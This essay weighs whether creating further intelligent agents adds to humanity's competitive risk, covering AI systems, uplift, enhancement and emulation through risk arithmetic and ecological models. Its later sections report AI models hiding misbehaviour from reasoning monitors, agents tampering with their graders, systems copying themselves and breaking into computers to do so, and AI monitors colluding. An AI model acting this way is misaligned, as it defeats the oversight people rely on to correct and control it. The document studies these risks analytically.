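# Does creating more intelligent agents add to the risk of competition with humanity?

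## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Uplift means raising an animal species towards human-level intelligence by breeding, genetic engineering or implants. In 2018 the science writer Edd Gent published an article that reviewed some relevant animal experiments and advised against uplift. He argued that animals that evolved need not be benevolent, however clever they become, and that conflict between intelligent species seems inevitable. Because people already face the prospect of plenty of competition from artificial intelligence (AI), he concluded that "adding a few more intelligent species to the mix isn't the best idea".

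Very little in that reasoning is specific to apes or dolphins. If it is sound, it probably also counts against making people cleverer, simulating human brains on computers, and building more AI systems alongside existing ones. But the reasoning is less clearly sound than it first appears.

The inference marked by "so" is doubtful. Suppose a grocer learns that a supermarket will open across the street next year, and that a second corner shop may open too. He might dread the second shop as one more rival. He might think it makes no difference, because the supermarket will ruin him either way. Or he might welcome it, because two small shops can buy stock jointly and oppose the supermarket's planning application together. The news about the supermarket is compatible with all three reactions. Gent's premise about AI is likewise compatible with more intelligent agents adding to the risk, making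 no difference to it, or reducing it.

### What the premise about AI allows

On the adds-to-risk view, each new kind of capable agent meaningfully raises the risk of competition with humanity. Its makers cannot know how it will behave until it exists, and by then it may be able to resist correction. Problems with AI do not make another kind of agent any safer, and a society dealing with one has less attention for the other.

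The historian Michael Bess gives a very general version of this argument in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. He argues that a created being is either genuinely autonomous, in which case it will eventually get around shutdown switches, built-in morality and rules of conduct, or it is not, in which case its usefulness is limited. He sees computing, robotics and the biological enhancement of people all heading towards such autonomous beings, and he would defer their creation until people were completely certain that no harm would follow. This dilemma is too stark, because autonomy comes in degrees and along several dimensions, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats it, and a being that could escape control might still not want to hurt anyone. The argument does support a weaker claim, that the makers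 of a new mind are partly guessing how it will behave. That is enough for the adds-to-risk view if the new mind is capable enough to matter.

The makes-no-difference view holds that creating other intelligent agents won't change the risk, because capable AI will come first and multiply fastest. On this view, by the time anyone has raised a talking chimpanzee or a generation of brilliant children, AI will either have taken control or have become safe enough to keep any other agents in check.

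Some people who want to create the newcomers concede part of this. An online *FAQ* defending reprogenetics, the engineering of future children's genomes, grants that the technology would be "almost totally useless" for reducing AI risk if human-level AI came within 15 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts such AI within 20 years, probably within five to ten, and calls it unlikely that anyone will have simulated a human brain by then. This argument depends on when each technology arrives. It also doesn't cover additional AI systems, one of the cases at issue, because they arrive together with the AI that supposedly settles the outcome.

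According to the reduces-risk view, a powerful agent is most dangerous when nothing of similar ability can watch it, so a wider range of capable agents provides more watchers. More intelligence should also help people with problems they haven't yet solved, such as how to control advanced AI.

One of its advocates is David Brin, whose *Uplift* novels imagine the project that Gent rejects. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brin hopes for AI systems varied enough to hold one another accountable, and in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (2026) he models this on how lawyers, businesses and scientists already compete. He argues in *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that people cannot do this policing themselves for much longer, because soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating. He admits that AI systems may find it hard to stay separate enough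 to compete sincerely, and that they would offer no protection if they colluded. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), the researcher who writes as tsvibt makes a different argument, about enhanced people. He asks whether making everybody less intelligent would lower the risk from AI. If it would not, and if today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the exact optimum, then raising it would probably help, though he says this is not really a proof.

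### The terms

An agent is a system, living or artificial, that pursues goals by choosing its own actions over many steps. A dog that opens a cupboard, drags out a bag of biscuits and tears it open is an agent, but a fridge that starts its motor whenever it warms up is not. Specialists have no agreed definition of artificial agents. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of them, instead lists typical properties: the system can reach a goal without precise instructions, it affects the world with little or no human mediation, and it acts as if it were pursuing a particular objective. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), put more weight on how complex the goal is. They compare the goal to a maze, which gets harder with every extra step and every extra choice at a junction. Because the definition used here requires many steps, it excludes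 a chatbot that answers a single question but includes the same model once somebody gives it a budget and a week to run an advertising campaign.

Competitive risk is the chance that other agents take so many resources, or so much decision-making power, that people can no longer secure their own future. Losing one flat to a higher bidder is ordinary competition. Competitive risk is closer to the position of a family when newcomers can outbid it for every home in town and also hold every seat on the council that writes the housing rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities become unaffordable even as the overall economy grows, and markets move too quickly for people to take part in economic decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only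 if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. Handing over jobs, even most jobs, does not meet that standard while people can still change the rules and reverse the decision.

Marginal risk is the change in total risk that comes from adding one more kind or group of agents to those that will exist anyway. Take a household with one dog that is thinking about a second. The marginal risk is the chance that somebody gets bitten with two dogs in the house, minus the chance with one. How dangerous the second dog would be on its own is a separate number. The marginal figure can even be negative, if company calms the first dog down. In symbols, if R(E) is the total risk from the agents E that will exist anyway, and N is the newcomer, then

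marginal risk = R(E with N) − R(E).

The adds-to-risk view expects a result clearly above zero, the makes-no-difference view a result near zero, and the reduces-risk view a result below it.

Choosing E is harder than doing the subtraction. AI developers already use marginal risk to judge their own models, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) they share no common baseline. Some comparisons start from an earlier state of the world, some from a company's own previous model, and others from competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if every company counts the AI it expects from its rivals as part of the background, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Each could be right that its own share of the danger is small even though together they produce all of it, which is a good reason to distrust a developer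 who says its next AI system makes no difference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a new agent that doubles a negligible risk may still add only a negligible amount.

Alignment is the degree to which an agent's goals fit what people want from it. A taxi driver paid by the meter and a passenger in a hurry agree on the destination but may want different routes. This poor alignment costs the passenger a few pounds. The harm is greater when the driver is more intelligent than the passenger and the passenger can't get out.

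AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. The everyday comparison is a colleague who could take over any desk in the building, payroll one day and contracts the next. A calculator beats everyone in the office and can only ever do sums. The term goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts, and people now use it for quite different things:

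- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) asks for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests AI with the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people.
- Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a computer allows. That leaves out physical work, and most actual jobs taken whole.
- The reprogenetics *FAQ* keeps the word for a system with fluid intelligence of its own and such advantages in improving itself that it would probably take over the world soon after its creation.

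Someone can therefore consistently hold that AGI has nearly arrived and that it may be decades away, if they are using a different definition of AGI for each claim. A forecast means little until the forecaster says which definition it uses.

As of December 2026, AI models are improving quickly at the skills that AI research needs, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and Mollick calls Anthropic's newest models "almost" AGI by his own definition. The models are weaker at open-ended work. Staff at METR, the evaluation group that produced the Kinniment and Shetty report, scored evaluations designed by AI and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). None of the six models in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2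 Astra at real work?* (2026) met the research institute Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Competing, winning and changing the outcome

These terms separate several questions that Gent's argument treats as one. He goes from "they would come into conflict with us" to "we should not add them", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first without several more steps.

In *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025), whether new agents would compete with people depends on the agents' motives. Agents that care about their own survival would compete with people over resources and decisions, much as another species would. Agents that serve their users also compete, but on their users' behalf. If an AI buys concert tickets for its owner before another person can, the real rivals are the two music fans. When Gent calls conflict inevitable, he means conflict with survival-driven agents.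 That may be fair for evolved animals, though even for them it is an assumption, and Brin, for one, looks forward to "potential partners in civilization", as he told Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*.

A species can compete with people without threatening their control over their own future, as rats have done by raiding grain stores for thousands of years. To threaten that control, a rival needs an advantage in something that decides who is in charge. This is usually taken to be superior intelligence. According to the second-species argument, people dominate other animals through intelligence and would lose control to something more intelligent. Greater numbers or speed might be enough without it. The first uplifted chimpanzees would have none of these advantages. They would be few, and at best about as intelligent as the people around them.

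Marginal risk is the risk an agent adds compared with what would happen without it. A rival strong enough to displace people adds little risk if something else would have displaced them first. An agent that could not win on its own can still change the risk a great deal if it helps or hinders one that might. So even if Gent is right that there would be a conflict and that people would lose it, his conclusion does not yet follow.

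### The candidates

We consider four kinds of new intelligent agent, which differ most in how soon they could arrive, how fast they could multiply and how much their motives would resemble those of humans.

AI systems already exist and are cheap to copy. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as saying that the computers used to train a model can later run millions of copies of it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, assuming they run on cheap models.

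Uplifted animals are at the other extreme. According to an article from the television channel Syfy, turning a chimpanzee into something like Caesar, the ape leader of the *Planet of the Apes* films, would probably take decades or centuries of invasive research and produce a new sort of chimp-like creature. Knowledge of present-day chimpanzees may therefore be a poor guide to what it would want.

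Enhanced humans would come from human intelligence amplification, meaning any method that makes living people or future children considerably more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. The *FAQ* notes that the genetic route has a built-in delay of 15 to 20 years because the children have to grow up, and its author suspects that methods for adults would also need decades of experiments. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one commenter considers it obvious that enhancement will lag far behind superintelligent AI, but the post's author disagrees and suggests that brain implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much quicker.

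A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that the first human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s if things go well, with error bars of 20 to 50 years. Schons expects early emulations to be generic composites, which would not meet this definition because they would not simulate a particular brain. An emulation is software, so in principle it can be copied like any other file. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips to run. At 20,000 chips each, the world's entire stock at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an emulation as mostly aligned "in a sense", since it would think as a person does,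 but raises concerns about someone so powerful and so cut off from the rest of humanity.

| Candidate | Speed of arrival | Speed of copying | Closeness to human motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Already here | Very fast, as far as chips allow | Uncertain; depends on training |
| Uplifted animals | Decades to centuries | Slow, one generation at a time | Unknown; perhaps some shared social instincts |
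| Enhanced humans | 15–20 years from birth for children; possibly decades for adult methods | Slow, one birth or one treatment at a time | Very close; they are people |
| Brain emulations | Late 2040s at the optimistic end | Fast in principle, held back at first by hardware | Close at first; could drift if they modify themselves |

Some dates in the table depend on others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human emulation might take somewhat over a year with superintelligent AI doing the research, so an early AGI could bring that row forward by decades. Uplifted animals and enhanced children would still need time to grow up. The most likely reason to think Gent's chimpanzees would change nothing is that they would arrive too late, which does not apply to the next AI system.

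## How a more capable kind of agent could displace people

A new kind of agent that arrives early enough to matter still needs a way to displace people, and most arguments that AI will find one start from a comparison between species. Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet whether any survive in the wild for another hundred years depends mostly on what people decide to do. According to the second-species argument, people would end up in the gorillas' position if something more intelligent came along. The argument doesn't include a mechanism. More intelligent agents might use up what people need or make people unnecessary, or agents that look after themselves might spread faster than agents that look after people.

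### The second-species argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in the first essay of his 2024 series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. It says that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. Carlsmith likes the intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic", partly because humans get to design AGIs, whereas gorillas had no say in the design of humans.

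*Second species argument for AI x-risk* (existential risk), a wiki page from the research group AI Impacts, argues that when people and other animals want the same land, people nearly always get it because of their superior cognitive abilities. If another "species" with even better cognitive abilities appears, it will control the future, and most of what people could have valued about that future will be lost. According to the page, AI will be that species. The argument has a large omission, which is what the new species would want. A more intelligent species with no interest in control would fit the premises and might leave people in charge.

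Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, puts the motives back in. His version has four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much better than people at using general cognitive skills to understand the world.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale, long-term goals, because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and some of the resulting goals will grow in scope.
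3. The goals will by default be misaligned, because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.
4. Such AIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. How easily they did so would depend on the speed of AI development, how transparent and constrained the systems were, and how well people cooperated.

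Ngo is most confident about superior intelligence, then about the AIs gaining control, then about misalignment, and least confident about large-scale goals, in each case assuming that the earlier premises of the argument hold. He also worries that his claims about goals rely too much on imagining AI as a person. Even if each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41%.

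The premise about intelligence has become easier to believe since 2020. Part of the premise about goals has too, because companies now deliberately build and sell AI agents, although it is still unclear whether any of these agents has large, lasting goals of its own. Among the other candidates, enhanced people would certainly have long-term goals, but mostly ordinary human ones, so misalignment is less of a worry. The first uplifted chimpanzees would not meet the premise about superior intelligence.

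AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* also includes objections to the idea that intelligence brings dominance. If it did, one would expect the animal kingdom to be ranked by intelligence, and it isn't. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths, but it isn't clear that elephants have dominated moths in any sense, and insects live everywhere without being very intelligent.

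This objection is good against a general law about animals but weaker against the argument about people. Elephants and moths rarely want the same thing, so elephants have little to gain by outcompeting moths. Intelligence might also add almost nothing to a species' control over the world until the species is intelligent enough for farming, writing and machinery, and then add a great deal. But only one species has ever passed such a threshold, and we can't tell from a single case which of its unusual traits gave it that control. Ngo himself thinks that intelligence alone was not enough, and that people also needed their "relentless drive to survive and thrive".

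Another difficulty is that "cognitive abilities" covers many separate skills. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic, but that gives it no power over people. Anyone making the argument therefore needs to specify which skills decide who is in charge. Planning, persuasion, organising large groups and inventing technology seem the most likely. An AI that surpasses people at mathematics and programming but remains worse at open-ended work, which is roughly the pattern at the end of 2026, is not yet a second species in this sense. It could still be dangerous, because banks, power grids and armies all run on software, so skill at programming gives more leverage than skill at arithmetic.

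People may also owe their position less to clever individuals than to culture, meaning everything they store and pass on through language, books and tools. This is a reason to worry less about a handful of uplifted chimpanzees, which would have no libraries or factories of their own, than about AI, which learns from an enormous stock of human writing. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, adds that AI systems could form larger groups than people can, because a human brain can keep up perhaps 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, while an AI might manage thousands or even millions.

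So the comparison with gorillas applies only in a narrower form. A new kind of agent threatens people's control if it is better than people at the skills that decide who has control, can organise, and wants things that people also want or need.

### Competition for resources

AI systems run on land, electricity, metals and cooling water, all of which people use too. Ecologists have a standard model of two species that share resources, named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let H be the number of people, as a fraction of the number the world could support if there were no AI. Let A be the number of AI systems, as a fraction of the number it could support if there were no people. Each group's carrying capacity, the largest population that its surroundings can keep going, is then 1. The model consists of two equations:

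dH/dt = r_H × H × (1 − H − aA)

dA/dt = r_A × A × (1 − A − bH)

The left-hand sides are how fast the two populations change, and r_H and r_A are their growth rates when they have plenty of room. The brackets measure how much room each population has left. People use up some of their own room (the −H term), and AI also uses some of it (the −aA term). The number a is AI's effect on people relative to people's effect on themselves, and b is people's effect on AI relative to AI's effect on itself.

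Each population settles when its bracket reaches zero, so that H = 1 − aA and A = 1 − bH. Solving these together gives:

H = (1 − a) / (1 − ab)

A = (1 − b) / (1 − ab)

Both groups survive if a and b are each below 1, meaning each group limits itself more than it limits the other. Suppose AI's effect on people is 0.8 and people's effect on AI is 0.4. The denominator of both fractions is 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. People settle at 0.2/0.68, about 0.29 of their capacity, and AI at 0.6/0.68, about 0.88. A world with room for 10 billion people would then hold 2.9 billion. The model treats this as coexistence, and the reduction occurs without AI attacking anyone.

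| AI's effect on people (a) | People's effect on AI (b) | People settle at | AI settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

If both effects are above 1, one group drives out the other, and which one wins depends partly on their starting numbers.

The growth rates do not appear in the solution, so as long as coexistence is possible, AI's ability to copy itself quickly affects how soon the two populations settle, but not the sizes they settle at. The value of a depends on both how much one AI takes from people and how many AIs the world can support, so it can rise without any individual AI taking more. If the world could support twice as many AIs, and each took as much as before, a would rise from 0.8 to 1.6 and b would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. This is the bottom row of the table, where people disappear.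 More efficient chips alone would not have this effect, because each AI would then take less.

The model is crude as a forecast. Human numbers don't simply rise until food runs out, and birth rates have fallen in many rich countries, so it makes more sense to read H as people's share of what they need than as a headcount. The effects a and b would also change with technology, and a third competitor would add new terms. The equations also leave out politics. People could lower a by setting aside farmland or rationing electricity, if they still had the power to enforce those rules.

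AI is most likely to displace people by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that this could leave people worse off without a war. He accepts that an AI able to get everything it wanted elsewhere could leave people alone. But an AI with an open-ended goal can find a use for any resource, and people can reduce their need for land, food and energy only so far. Economic growth alone does not solve this. It shrinks the share of resources needed to support people, but an AI that does not care about them still loses a little by leaving them that share. Much of the danger depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to it grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people. He says that the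 premise could be false, and an AI with limited wants might take little from people however intelligent it was.

The Lotka–Volterra equations also don't account for one group depending on the other. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a different model, in which AI systems suffer shared breakdowns and rely on people to restore them. As the human population shrinks, AI failures increase, and the smaller number of working AIs does less harm to people. Under the model's assumptions, this prevents AI from driving the human population to zero, but the protection disappears once AI can do its own repairs.

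### Replacement without conflict

Being needed also protected horses in the United States for a long time. Tractors and motor vehicles took over their work without any conflict between people and horses, and, as Mohseni notes, most of the horse and mule population then disappeared. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose their place in a similar way, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI trying to seize power.

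*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that firms, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can force them to, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, but more because these institutions need people to function. About 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. A coffee shop depends on customers with money to spend, and most of them earn it by working.

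Suppose AI does most work better and more cheaply than people. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to a firm that doesn't. Employers stop training people for jobs they expect to automate, which makes automation even more attractive. As wages shrink, the part of the economy that responds to what ordinary people want to buy shrinks too.

Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has good reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. That reason is weaker in a state that lives on oil revenue, and would be weaker in one that lived on taxes from AI companies. Such a state would also need fewer human soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse orders. Culture could also lose a safeguard. Ideologies that badly harm their followers have tended to die out along with the communities that held them, but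 this limit would disappear if AI systems could keep an ideology alive without human followers.

Trouble in one of these systems makes the others harder to repair. If wages collapse, the obvious remedy is for the state to distribute the wealth that AI produces, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. This could happen while people were richer than ever, with lower crime and better public services. It would become a competitive risk once people could no longer change course.

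The argument is weakest where it moves from lost wages to lost wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, points out that people would still own the companies, the chips and the land. If AIs earn no wages, the income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition between easily copied AIs may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than 50%. The result would be an economy in which a few people held nearly all the power. The reply's guess is that a future in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone is still disempowered is about ten times less likely than either that concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

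This seems right about the handful of people who would control the leading governments and AI companies. They would have strong reasons to keep their power, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. It is much less reassuring for everyone else. Rule by a few hundred shareholders does not strictly count as competitive risk, because humans would still hold power, but that distinction may matter little to someone with no shares and no effective vote.

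The same reply argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because millions of AI systems could work on alignment while it was still growing. A long period of mildly misaligned AI may therefore be unstable. The AIs would either help fix the problem or turn out to be misaligned enough to cause a more familiar disaster. But its author also describes a world in which this would not happen. About 20 companies compete to sell AI that flatters its users, people come to regard AI projects of no human value as a fair use of resources, and anyone who objects loses business and status. He finds this case for gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected.

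*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper about liability for AI agents, offers another reply, which is that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxing AIs may discourage work less than taxing people does, since AIs may have no clear sense of leisure. The vote matters a great deal at the start, while governments still need their voters. Later it could become a formality, with politicians relying on AI to draft the laws and explain them, which is a reason to use the vote early.

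Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* feedback only ever makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue, organise and fight back. They also react to what they expect to happen, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail. He thinks that fear of advanced AI could disrupt societies before advanced AI does. That makes an unopposed slide less likely, but a future with more conflict is not obviously safer.

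Experience so far is mildly encouraging. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* notes that people do not generally seem to be disempowered by owning software far superior to themselves, even when it makes many of the decisions. For example, a satnav chooses the route to a destination the driver has chosen. But satnavs are not much evidence about software that chooses the goals itself, which is the kind people worry about.

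Employment and wages are natural places to look for signs that AI has begun to replace people, and research from 2025 gives a mixed picture. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers from 2023 and 2024 to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. The two results are compatible, because firms can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay. Both studies cover AI much weaker than the systems of late 2026.

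Even excellent employment figures would not rule out later displacement. In a simple model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse shortly before automation is complete. We would therefore expect wages to rise at first whether or not people stay useful in the long run. The paper recommends also tracking measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money that AI spends unsupervised.

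### Selection among the newcomers

Carlsmith found it reassuring that people get to build the new species. Hendrycks argues that this may not help for long, because which AI systems spread will matter more than what their designers intended. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Genes are only one way to meet these conditions.

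AI systems easily meet all three conditions, even though people design them. Many companies build different models, and their customers adapt those models to different jobs. New models resemble old ones because developers reuse designs, data and code, and copy whatever works for their rivals. Popular models run on more computers and get successors, while unpopular ones disappear. Retraining weakens the resemblance, because developers can try to remove traits they dislike from the next version. But they can do this only for traits they notice, and a hidden trait can pass from one model to the next as reliably as a popular one.

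Meeting the conditions for evolution does not make something dangerous. Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft now builds its replacement on the same technology as Chrome, a rival browser. For decades, browsers have varied, inherited features from earlier ones and competed without becoming a danger. To conclude that evolving AI systems would be dangerous, Hendrycks needs the further claim that selfish systems will outcompete considerate ones.

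Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent to spread at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives examples from nature, such as lions that kill cubs and viruses that evolve proteins to get past the body's defences. Hendrycks also compares an AI agent instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has more options, so it should earn more for its owner, and competitors will then want one like it. An agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if neither wants to survive.

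He also thinks that competition has already reduced safety somewhat. People could inspect the rules inside Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. AlphaZero taught itself chess, and its reasoning was much harder to follow. Language models then acquired abilities that their makers had not predicted. This history shows that buyers and developers preferred performance to transparency, but not that they prefer selfishness, a different trait that customers have good reason to avoid.

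Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers are like animal breeders. Wolves evolved under natural selection, but people bred dogs from them, partly for docility. They argue that the more intelligent agents with foresight direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles natural selection, and that ruthless competition between breeders need not produce ruthless animals. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry does accept that Darwinian selection reliably produces selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it would work just as well in computers as in living things. The disagreement is about whether AI is evolving under Darwinian selection.

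Companies still mostly decide which AI models to train, sell and retire. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish this "breeder" scenario from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems spread and compete without anyone in charge, and they worry about both. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeders of AI can only test how a system behaves, and that such tests can miss a rare but catastrophic failure. A summary from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect who controls the animals' reproduction, whereas AI developers breed for cognitive ability, which may be exactly what an AI needs to escape control. *Reply to Boudry* also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions to do so, and others in which they broke into computers to copy themselves. These experiments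 make the ecosystem scenario easier to imagine, though they don't show evolution.

Selecting AI agents for docility is also harder than breeding docile dogs, because the agents may learn what their evaluators are looking for. Lo and Zhao describe research in which penalising misbehaviour visible in AI models' written reasoning led the models to hide it. They also describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. In Lo and Zhao's model, weak penalties fail to discourage selfish behaviour, but very strong ones can give agents more to gain from faking good behaviour or evading control than from behaving well.

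Mohseni works out how much policing would be enough. Suppose that AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to people, and a misaligned variant leaves nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and then take away a fraction s of what it has. The aligned variant keeps 1 − x, and the misaligned one keeps 1 − sq on average. So misaligned variants spread if

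sq < x

If aligned AIs give people 30% of their resources, misaligned AIs that give nothing keep that 30% for themselves. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take 80% of what they have, the expected penalty is 40%, which outweighs the gain, and the misaligned AIs die out. If monitors catch only 30% of them, the expected penalty drops to 24% and they take over. The more aligned AIs give to people, the larger the penalty has to be, because misaligned AIs gain more by giving nothing.

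The monitors may be AI systems drawn from the same population, in which case the misaligned ones won't report each other. The chance of catching an offender then falls as offenders become more common. In the example with a 40% penalty, this creates a tipping point when misaligned variants make up 1 − 0.3/0.4, or 25%, of the population. They die out if their share is below that and take over if it is above. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, which will be difficult if only AI is quick enough to do it.

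Selection can also favour AI that helps people. In Lo and Zhao's model, copies of the same AI share weights and computers, so one fault can disable thousands of them at once. If people first restore the AIs that have helped them, a lineage that spends resources on helping people can outgrow one that doesn't. This works only if people can tell which AIs have helped and the AIs still need people to repair them. Even then, selection may favour less help than people need to survive.

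People would also have to keep checking which AIs deserve help. This takes time and money, while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, including those who never check. Lo and Zhao find that when the benefits are shared equally, people who skip the checking do better than people who don't, and the checking dies out. A growing number of AI systems adds to the difficulty, because the same amount of human help has to be shared among more systems.

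## How the risks from several kinds of agents combine

Gent's worry was about adding other intelligent species to a world that already has AI, so a model with AI as the only rival can't settle whether that worry is right. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) thinks the case for caution about creating agents much more intelligent than people "would apply, in similar ways, to new biological agents". But the combined risk from two dangers rarely equals the sum of their separate risks, and one danger can sometimes reduce the other.

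### Independent risks

Let p be the chance that AI brings catastrophe, meaning that people permanently lose the ability to secure their own future. Let q be the chance that a second kind of agent, the newcomer, would do the same. Suppose for now that the two are independent, so that knowing how things went with AI would tell you nothing about how they would go with the newcomer. People have to come through both dangers, and the chance of that is (1 − p)(1 − q). The total risk is therefore

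1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = p + q(1 − p)

Without the newcomer the risk would be p. Subtracting this gives

marginal risk = q(1 − p)

For example, if p is 50% and q is 5%, AI would ruin 50 of 100 possible futures. The newcomer would ruin five, but on average AI would ruin half of those anyway, so the newcomer adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk. If p were 10%, the newcomer would add 4.5 points, and if p were 90%, it would add 0.5.

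This is exactly the makes-no-difference view. The more dangerous AI is, the less risk a newcomer adds, but as long as the newcomer doesn't change p, it never lowers the total risk. Half a point may also matter more than it seems. When p is 90%, the newcomer lowers the chance that people survive from 10% to 9.5%, a twentieth of the chance they had left. It removes the same fraction whatever p is.

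Small additions also accumulate. If p is 50%, ten independent newcomers with a 5% risk each would together add about 20 percentage points, although each would add at most 2.5.

The view therefore depends on p being high, and many people who worry about AI don't think it is. In 2021 Carlsmith estimated a risk of about 5% that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and in 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. If p is anywhere near those figures, a newcomer adds almost all of q. The precise values don't deserve much weight. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and found no single best way to produce such numbers. The values of p and q used here are only illustrative.

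### Shared causes

The two risks are probably not independent, because the same governments, courts and laboratories would have to deal with both AI and the newcomer. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that these institutions are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, AI brings catastrophe with probability 90% and the newcomer with probability 9%. If they are strong, the figures are 10% and 1%. The averages are still 50% and 5%, but the newcomer now adds only 0.9 percentage points to the total risk instead of 2.5, because it is dangerous mainly when AI would probably cause a catastrophe anyway.

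More generally, as long as the newcomer does not change p,

marginal risk = q − (the chance that both would bring catastrophe)

If several kinds of agents could exploit the same weakness, their risks overlap more, and each new kind adds less to the total. The risks can also overlap less than they would if they were independent. For example, if a world that banned advanced AI put its money into engineering animals and people instead, these new agents would be most dangerous in the futures where AI was not, and they might add nearly the full 5 points.

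The 0.9 is little comfort because the total risk in the example still averages 50.9% (90.9% with weak institutions and 10.9% with strong ones). Ensuring strong institutions would remove 40 points of risk, whereas banning the newcomer would remove less than one. If the dangers share a cause, it is usually better to work on that cause.

The newcomer may itself weaken the institutions. A regulator with 200 inspectors who now have to watch two kinds of agent will watch each of them less closely. Suppose that the newcomer changes the risk from AI from p to p′. Then

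marginal risk = (p′ − p) + q(1 − p′)

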